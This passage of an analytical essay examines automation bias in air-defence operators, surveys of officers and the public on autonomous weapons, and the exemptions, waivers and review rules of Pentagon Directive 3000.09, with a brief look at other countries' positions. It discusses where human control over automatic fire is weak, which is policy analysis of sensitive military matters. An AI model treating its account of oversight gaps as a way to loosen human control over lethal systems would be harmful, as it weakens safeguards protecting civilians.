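*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a much larger experiment, with a task closer to air defence. It surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of their wings and tails. After five practice rounds, they identified ten more aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each, about as long as some captains had to decide in the Red Sea. In most rounds they then received a second opinion, right or wrong at random, after which they could change their answer. The survey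 attributed the opinion to either an AI system or a human analyst, and described the adviser as either thoroughly tested or still in testing.

The people who knew least about AI changed their answers after its advice about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that people with a little knowledge overestimate how well they understand the technology. They may be right, but the measure counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. Participants also got only about half of the practice rounds right, the same as guessing, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice.

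Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of rounds with advice, far less often than in Holbrook's experiments. But about half of that advice agreed with them, so the rate when the advice disagreed would be roughly twice as high. Neither experiment varied what the operator was defending or whether their side was losing. Both concern a general habit that could make human approval less useful in any of these situations.

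### What officers trust and what they support

Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. His experiment, described in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (2023), varied whether AI made battlefield or strategic decisions and whether people or machines oversaw it. Compared with a group that read none of these details, officers trusted the AI about 19 percent less when a machine oversaw its strategic decisions and about 11 percent less when people did.

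Of the four combinations, officers most supported battlefield AI with little or no human oversight, but they trusted it significantly less than they supported it. Lushenko suggests that they expected it to shorten the time between finding a target and firing, which senior leaders consider essential against a strong rival. This fits Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance. An officer's distrust of a weapon therefore doesn't reliably predict whether that officer would oppose its use.

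A second experiment bears more directly on threatened assets and the consequences of error. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) asked officers to imagine a large war against an equally strong enemy and rate their trust in different AI technologies. Nine features varied at random, including the number of civilians killed, the number of American soldiers saved, and the system's precision and autonomy. On a scale from 0 to 1, the highest number of civilian deaths lowered trust by 0.31 compared with almost none. Full autonomy lowered it by 0.09 compared with control shared between person and machine, and the greatest precision raised it by 0.11 compared with the least.

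These figures show that officers judged the technology partly by its consequences. They do not show that officers care three times as much about civilian deaths as about autonomy, because the jump from almost no deaths to the highest number was a far bigger change than the change in autonomy. Civilian deaths affected officers' trust more than the number of soldiers saved did. One officer would accept civilian casualties "if it saves at least as many US soldiers", which gives the two equal weight.

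The officers rated a technology on paper and all imagined the same war, so the survey cannot show whether they would accept more errors if they were losing. They may also have pictured different things when they read about human control, such as a person who carefully checks each target or one who presses a button when told.

People may also distrust a machine for reasons unrelated to its error rate. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of advice on ethical choices in military scenarios, participants often doubted that a computer could judge right and wrong, even when they agreed with its advice. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer."

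### Protecting one's own troops

Surveys of the public are further from the decision to fire, but some have tested more directly whether the value of a threatened asset matters. In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter found that most Americans, including most military personnel, opposed autonomous weapons. Horowitz (2016), in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, tested whether this opposition depended on what the weapons were for. Support rose when he told respondents that the weapons would protect American troops or that they were more effective than the alternatives.

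In *How not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), Carpenter objected that all of Horowitz's scenarios favoured the weapons. Horowitz replied in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016) that some respondents had read that the weapons were no more effective than others. He conceded that none had read that they were worse, and that he had used a convenience sample. He said the two disagreed mostly about survey methods, since Carpenter preferred open questions without a scenario. Varying whether the weapons protect troops is a reasonable way to test the effect of a threatened asset. A greater weakness is that respondents were judging a policy from the safety of home, so their answers show only that civilians accept autonomous weapons more readily when soldiers' lives are at stake.

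Error rates seem to have a large effect on public attitudes. In a 2022 paper, *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka asked 999 Americans to imagine a United Nations force about to attack a suspected insurgent camp in a Nigerian village. Respondents chose between a remotely piloted drone and one that selected its own target. Only 7 percent chose the autonomous drone when the survey did not compare the risks of hitting civilians. The paper's odds ratios imply that this rose to about 13 percent when respondents read that the risks were equal, and to about 60 percent when they read that the autonomous drone's risk was modestly lower. A much lower risk produced no significant further rise.

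This comes close to testing the effect of the machine's additional mistakes, the difference between fM and fH in the expected-loss model. It also suggests why people start out opposed. In a separate survey, 300 Americans estimated the risk of misidentification at about 55 percent for the autonomous drone and 37 percent for the piloted one. But people who thought the risks were equal also tended to prefer the pilot, so beliefs about error don't explain all the opposition. Telling respondents that officers would answer for unlawful deaths made no significant difference.

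Accuracy figures had no detectable effect on the Hoover wargame's players, perhaps because they feared that any mistake could start a war. The drone survey involved no such danger and gave respondents a human error rate for comparison. Either difference could explain why they changed their minds so readily.

In *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues ran a similar experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk of misidentification changed support in much the same way in all four countries, although Chinese respondents were more favourable overall. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. An aggressive state would usually be the graver threat, so this is slight evidence against the idea that a greater threat makes the public more willing to delegate.

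None of these surveys tested the effect of desperation. Researchers could do so by telling half the respondents that their country was about to lose the war and keeping the weapon's error rate the same for everyone. Even then, they would learn only how people at a desk think a losing army should behave, and a commander whose defences were collapsing might behave differently.

### Approval without judgement

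In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts argue that air-defence operators can lose control of a weapon while keeping the formal power to approve or stop its shots. In their view, real control requires operators to understand how the system selects targets and where it tends to fail, to know what else is happening in the airspace, and to have enough time and mental capacity to question the machine.

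Bode and Watts think that decades of automation have eroded these abilities. As the system takes over more of the work, operators get less practice and less information about how it reached its answer, while faster missiles leave less time to check. They end up supervising a process they cannot follow, yet remain responsible for catching its mistakes. This can happen without anyone deciding to delegate. The operator's approval becomes a slightly weaker check each time a programmer adds a new category of target, a training school shortens a course or an enemy buys a faster missile. Bode and Watts also worry that militaries will accept this reduced role as normal and apply the same standard to newer weapons.

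The experiments support part of this argument, since people who could not check a machine's answer often adopted it. Reliable machines may make the problem worse. Earlier research reviewed by Kahn and colleagues found that people followed more bad advice from a consistently accurate aid than from one whose accuracy varied. An operator who rarely sees errors gets little practice at spotting them.

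Bode and Watts rely heavily on accidents, in which nobody stopped the bad shot, and militaries seldom publicise the occasions when an operator correctly refused to fire. In the Tornado case, the Patriot crew may have had enough time but too little information and training. Delegation of this kind also results partly from officials' decisions, such as how long to train Patriot crews and what to teach them. As Bode and Watts would expect, officials may not have seen these as decisions about delegation, but they could have chosen differently.

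Records alone make it hard to tell whether approval has become a formality. If a machine is right 99 times out of 100, a careful operator and a careless one will approve almost the same number of shots. A military could distinguish them by planting false recommendations in exercises. A crew that caught none of 50 would very likely catch fewer than 6 percent of such errors in general, and its approval would add little except delay. That result would be a better guide to how much the force has delegated than whether its manuals describe the operator as "in the loop" or "on the loop."

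### Restoring judgement through training and design

Kahn and colleagues offer some evidence that training can help. In May 2025 they gave the aircraft-identification task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier international survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice 3.9 percent of the time, compared with 9.0 percent for the civilians. Counting only the rounds in which the AI was wrong, and adjusting for differences such as age and skill at the task, the rates were about 8 and 18 percent. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as thoroughly tested, but this description made almost no difference to the civilians.

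Training is only one possible explanation. The cadets had chosen a military career and came from one academy, while the civilians came from nine countries and had answered three years earlier, when fewer people had used AI. Cadets also did much better at the task, getting 77 percent of practice answers correct compared with the civilians' 52 percent, though adjusting for this did not remove the difference. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove training was the cause. An experiment that trained a randomly chosen half of the cadets would give a clearer answer.

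The paper reports that cadets and civilians each rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of rounds, so the cadets were no better at accepting good advice. That figure probably exaggerates both groups' distrust. If the AI was right about half the time, they would have had to reject roughly nine out of ten correct recommendations. The count seems to include people who already had the right answer and kept it, so it is weak evidence that training failed to reduce under-trust.

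Horowitz and Kahn's larger survey gives some support for teaching people about AI. Among participants who had done badly during practice, accuracy in using the AI's advice rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as their background in AI increased. That background was not randomly assigned, however, and people who know about AI may differ in other ways.

Interface designers can also make people think before they defer to the machine. Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring a period of deliberation before the machine gives its recommendation, or showing the recommendation only when the operator asks for it. Similar measures reduced over-trust in an experiment on planning healthy meals, a very different task from air defence. Asking for the operator's own answer first is unlikely to be enough, because Holbrook's participants had already given theirs before the robot disagreed and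 still changed it most of the time.

Deliberation also takes time, and it helps only if the operator has evidence that does not come from the machine. A battery crew tracking an unidentified aircraft for several minutes has time for a ten-second pause, but the crew of a last-ditch gun like Phalanx has to deliberate before switching it to automatic.

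## What written rules allow

A crew can weigh the risks before switching a last-ditch gun to automatic, but officials will have done much of that weighing years earlier in written policy. The most detailed public example is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and rewritten in 2023. Most of its conditions correspond to quantities in the expected-loss model, though it contains no formula. The main quantity without a corresponding condition is n, the number of harmless tracks within range.

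### Who picks the target

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sorts weapons by whether a person or the weapon selects the target. An autonomous weapon selects its own targets, while a semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous one that a person can stop "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the 2023 version kept the 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon almost unchanged.

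The boundary matters because semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the strictest review. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not. Just Security describes a hard case in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have since scattered. If the drones search for the tanks one by one, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group the commander chose.

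All these weapons must allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". According to a 2018 government paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the term is deliberately flexible, and the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. Judgement covers broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require manual control. A captain who switches Phalanx to automatic may therefore have exercised all the judgement required, even if nobody looks at the missile it shoots down hours later.

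Officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official claims that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". The directive does not require this, and much of it explains how the department may approve weapons that choose their own targets.

### The senior review

A new autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior Pentagon officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The research chief joins them for the first, and the acquisition chief for the second.

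The Pentagon requires officials to verify that an autonomous weapon will complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intends, and that it will otherwise stop or request instructions from an operator. The limit on area was added in 2023. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 version of the policy, concludes in *NOTEWORTHY* that the Pentagon cannot field an autonomous weapon with no limits on time and area.

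The officials also check how the design deals with risks to "non-targets", and whether the testing is adequate given the possible consequences of a mistaken engagement. A weapon whose errors would do more harm therefore needs stronger evidence of reliability. The directive sets no maximum error rate. Its glossary defines minimising failures as reducing mistaken engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not avoiding all risk by never firing. This definition allows for a tradeoff between mistaken and missed engagements but leaves others to decide how many mistaken engagements are acceptable to prevent a given number of missed ones.

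A substantial change to an approved weapon's software, mission, targets or surroundings requires a new review. The rule would have made sense for Patriot, whose engineers borrowed its automatic mode from a system designed for much less air traffic. But a weapon like Patriot might never have needed the senior review.

### The exemption, clause by clause

The directive exempts some supervised defensive weapons from senior review. Each condition for the exemption makes it easier to justify letting a machine decide to fire.

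| Words in the exemption | Condition | Effect in the model |
|---|---|---|
| "Operator-supervised" | A person is watching and can stop the weapon | Limits how long an error can continue |
| "Materiel targets" | The weapon aims at objects, not people | Usually lowers C |
| "Local defense" | The threat is to something nearby | Usually lowers n |
| "Time-critical" | A person has too little time to approve a shot | Raises mH |
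| "Saturation attacks" | There are too many attackers to handle one by one | Raises mH |
| "Personnel" in the installation or on the platform | People will die if the defence fails | Raises L |

An attack qualifies if it either leaves little time to respond or involves many weapons, such as a single fast missile or a large raid of slow drones. Phalanx meets every condition in the table. Trophy does too, if its crew can switch it off quickly enough to count as supervising it.

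Patriot's automatic mode in 2003 would probably have qualified for the exemption too. Its operators could abort a missile in flight, and it protected troops from fast-arriving ballistic missiles. It still contributed to the deaths of allied airmen. The word "materiel" excludes a soldier on foot as a target but not an aircraft with two people inside, and the exemption applies no matter how many friendly aircraft are expected nearby. Senior reviewers would have had to consider risks to non-targets, but exempt weapons don't go through their review.

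Exempt weapons still need testing, trained operators and a legal review, and acquisition officials must record why the exemption applies. Regional commanders may not use an exempt weapon outside the conditions of its exemption without specific approval from the senior officials. Without that approval, a commander could not, for instance, take a gun approved for shooting down missiles and set it to attack trucks.

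The exemption also does not require anyone to switch the weapon on, or to believe an attack is likely before doing so. It would have allowed the captains of the Stark and the Hanit to leave their guns off, and it allows a captain on a quiet patrol to leave one on, although the invented figures suggest this would cause far more mistaken shots than it would prevent losses. The directive leaves that decision to the commander's "appropriate care" and the rules of engagement.

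### Assets with nobody aboard

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) exempted supervised weapons from senior approval only if they defended manned installations or provided onboard defence of manned platforms. A supervised weapon guarding a drone ship needed approval. One would expect stricter rules for assets without a crew, because less is lost if the defence fails.

The 2023 version of the directive exempts supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Scharre points out that it doesn't require these weapons to be for local defence against time-critical or saturation attacks, as it does for weapons that defend crewed assets. The directive's flow chart leaves out this condition too, so the omission was probably deliberate.

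Militia boats might approach an American ship near Taiwan slowly enough for a person to approve each shot. On a crewed destroyer, an automatic mode for firing at such boats would need senior review, because the attack is neither time-critical nor a saturation attack. On an uncrewed ship, the same mode would apparently be exempt from that review. The fishermen in the boats would be in the same danger from both ships, and there is less reason to risk killing them when there is no American crew to protect.

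One argument for the change is that the supervisor of an uncrewed ship may be hundreds of miles away on a slow or jammed link, which makes a missed engagement more likely under human control. But the order to stop travels over the same link, so the supervision that justifies the exemption is weakest when an enemy is jamming. Another change raises a similar problem. The 2012 text required weapons defending a crewed ship to be on board, where a sailor could shut them down by hand, but since 2023 they have been allowed elsewhere on the network.

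Attack drones must still go through the stricter approval process. The 2012 directive barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from choosing new targets if they lost contact with their operators. The 2023 text drops that sentence, but a drone designed to choose new targets after losing contact has an autonomous mode and so needs the senior review. Under the written rules, then, jamming justifies letting a machine finish an attack that a person has chosen, but letting it pick a new target requires special approval.

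### Urgent need

The directive comes closest to providing for desperation by allowing the senior review to be waived for "urgent military need", a term it does not define. The 2012 version required the three reviewing officials to request a waiver together. Under the 2023 version, as Scharre notes, any one of the senior officials can request it, so a doubtful colleague can no longer block the request.

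A losing force could thus lawfully field a weapon that had not passed the review, and do so quite quickly. The defence act for fiscal 2026 now requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service. This may discourage weak requests, but it gives Congress no power to keep the weapon off the battlefield.

### The update that was due in September

NSPM-11, the White House memorandum of 5 June 2026 on AI in national security, gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. It may have finished one without publishing it, since the law requires it to tell the defence committees about any change within 30 days but does not require public notice. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex.

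The White House said little about how the update should handle firing authority. The new version must support AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", and the Pentagon must review it every year. The memorandum calls for AI to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor a system and take corrective action. A weapon with a human on the loop would meet that definition, since it doesn't require a person to approve each shot.

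NSPM-11 is firmer about suppliers, ordering agencies to ensure that no company can block or disable an AI system that American forces depend on. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the dispute that preceded the memorandum, in which the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic for refusing to remove contractual safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. If the government wins such disputes, its own rules will be the main restraint on how commanders use these systems.

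Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to the Pentagon in June to ask how the new directive would prevent friendly fire. According to his office's summary of the letter, he also asked whether the department had studied the risk that an enemy might deliberately cause an autonomous weapon to misfire so that allies would stop letting American forces use their bases and airspace. Those questions concern the exemption's main gap, because much of the harm an automatic defence can do depends on traffic and allied aircraft.

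### Congress, targeting doctrine and drones

A directive is easy to change, and some senators want firmer rules. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defence bill on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would write the existing review into law and require that people be able to supervise autonomous weapons, intervene and take manual control. Read literally, that requirement is stricter than the directive, which allows the Pentagon to approve weapons that nobody can stop once they are active. But the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

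The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" without settling what it means. Its most useful provisions may be the less prominent ones that would require weapons to record how they selected targets and the Pentagon to collect data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Commanders lack reliable error rates, and data on near misses would help supply them much faster than data on shootdowns, because shootdowns are rare. The draft also gives the operational testing office more work, although the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

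The draft would prohibit using AI or autonomy for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. It had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS reported on it in the summer, so it was still a committee proposal and did not bind commanders.

Other changes affect the steps before a weapon fires. Life.ru, a Russian news site with state funding, relayed a Bloomberg report in June that the Pentagon had revised its targeting doctrine to give AI a larger role in choosing what to strike. This secondhand account is weak evidence for the details. A larger role in targeting would not by itself permit a machine to fire, but it could leave the person who approves a strike with little independent information. Directive 3000.09 might not cover this, because it applies to weapon systems and not to all the software that suggests targets for them.

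Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's October counter-drone memorandum deals mainly with getting equipment into service. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials must now treat delays in approving such equipment as an operational risk. The memorandum speeds up safety reviews, software approvals and permission to use radio frequencies. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a corrected version from November, which is also aimed at approvals. Neither report mentions a change in who may authorise a shot. The policy could still affect delegation indirectly, since reviewers who must answer for every delay may accept less testing.

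### Other countries and the Geneva talks

Since 2018, China has called for a ban on a narrow class of autonomous weapons. In a 2022 working paper for the UN talks, it listed five features of an unacceptable autonomous weapon: it is lethal, acts without human control throughout its task, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five, as the paper seems to mean, almost nothing in service would qualify, and a ship's gun with an off switch certainly would not.

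Britain rejects weapons that select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase about as flexible as the American one. It says it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any, yet its warships carry the Phalanx gun, which has an automatic mode. Using that mode is consistent with British policy only if supervising the gun, or deciding when to switch it on, counts as enough involvement. Russia has long argued that existing law is sufficient.

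These governments use different language, but none would forbid an automatic last-ditch defence against missiles. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, which favours binding rules, wrote in 2023 that China, Russia, Britain, Israel and the United States were among the countries that had consistently opposed negotiating a treaty. China's proposed ban is narrow enough to be consistent with that opposition.

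About 30 countries want a full ban on autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service, but the United States does not support one. Governments have discussed these weapons since 2014 at a UN forum in Geneva, where a group of experts has considered political declarations and proposals for regulation. The forum works by consensus, so a few objectors can block an agreement. For now, captains and battery commanders will keep following national rules.

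### How much to leave to the commander

Air-defence commanders already set a weapons control status for crewed batteries, and those who favour discretion would treat an automatic mode as another setting of the same kind. A commander may know that a raid is coming or that friendly jets will land in ten minutes, and a directive written three years earlier cannot account for either. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator from South Dakota, told NOTUS that innovation could make a policy on this technology outdated within six months. After the F/A-18 shootdown in 2003, Patriot units needed central permission for every engagement, which Hawley thought left them unable to do their job.

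A battery crew under orders to fire freely can still hesitate over a track that looks odd, but a machine fires at whatever meets its criteria. A commander setting an automatic mode therefore needs finer controls than "hold", "tight" and "free", such as limits on the type of target, the area and the hours of operation.

Supporters of fixed rules distrust decisions made under pressure. A tired commander may worry more about being blamed for a lost ship than about shooting down an airliner, and a desperate one may barely consider the passengers. Officials writing a rule in peacetime can properly consider those passengers' lives. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, made the moral case to NOTUS: "Lethal decisions require a conscience, not just an algorithm." Horowitz, who worked on the directive's 2023 revision, is less worried about changes to it because he expects the military to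 insist on reliable weapons. But he thinks it would be useful for Congress to write the central role of human decisions into law.

The known incidents only partly support the fear that pressure in battle will lead militaries to give machines too much freedom to fire. The Vincennes incident shows how badly stress can distort judgement, but a person approved the firing, so a rule requiring human approval would not have prevented it. The Army's excessive trust in Patriot came from years of training and procurement, before anyone was under fire. The crews of the Stark and the Hanit used too little automation. None of these cases clearly shows a commander loosening the rules on automatic fire because a battle was going badly, though militaries have little reason to publicise such a case.

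Written rules can also loosen without any battle. According to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), the 2023 revision kept the core of the directive and tightened several requirements. It also made waivers easier to request and opened the exemption to uncrewed ships. An annual review could make such changes more frequent. A statute would be harder to change, which is an advantage if the rule is sound but a danger if its drafters misjudged the next war.

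Fixed rules are easier to justify for harms a commander is badly placed to judge. A captain can see a boat closing on the ship but cannot easily estimate whether sinking it would start a war with China, so a ban on automatic fire at crewed boats makes sense even for a very good captain. The timing of automatic fire against missiles is better left to the commander, because it depends on local warning and traffic. But a rule could still require the commander to check what else is flying before turning the mode on. The present exemption does not require this, and Patriot's record in 2003 suggests that it should.
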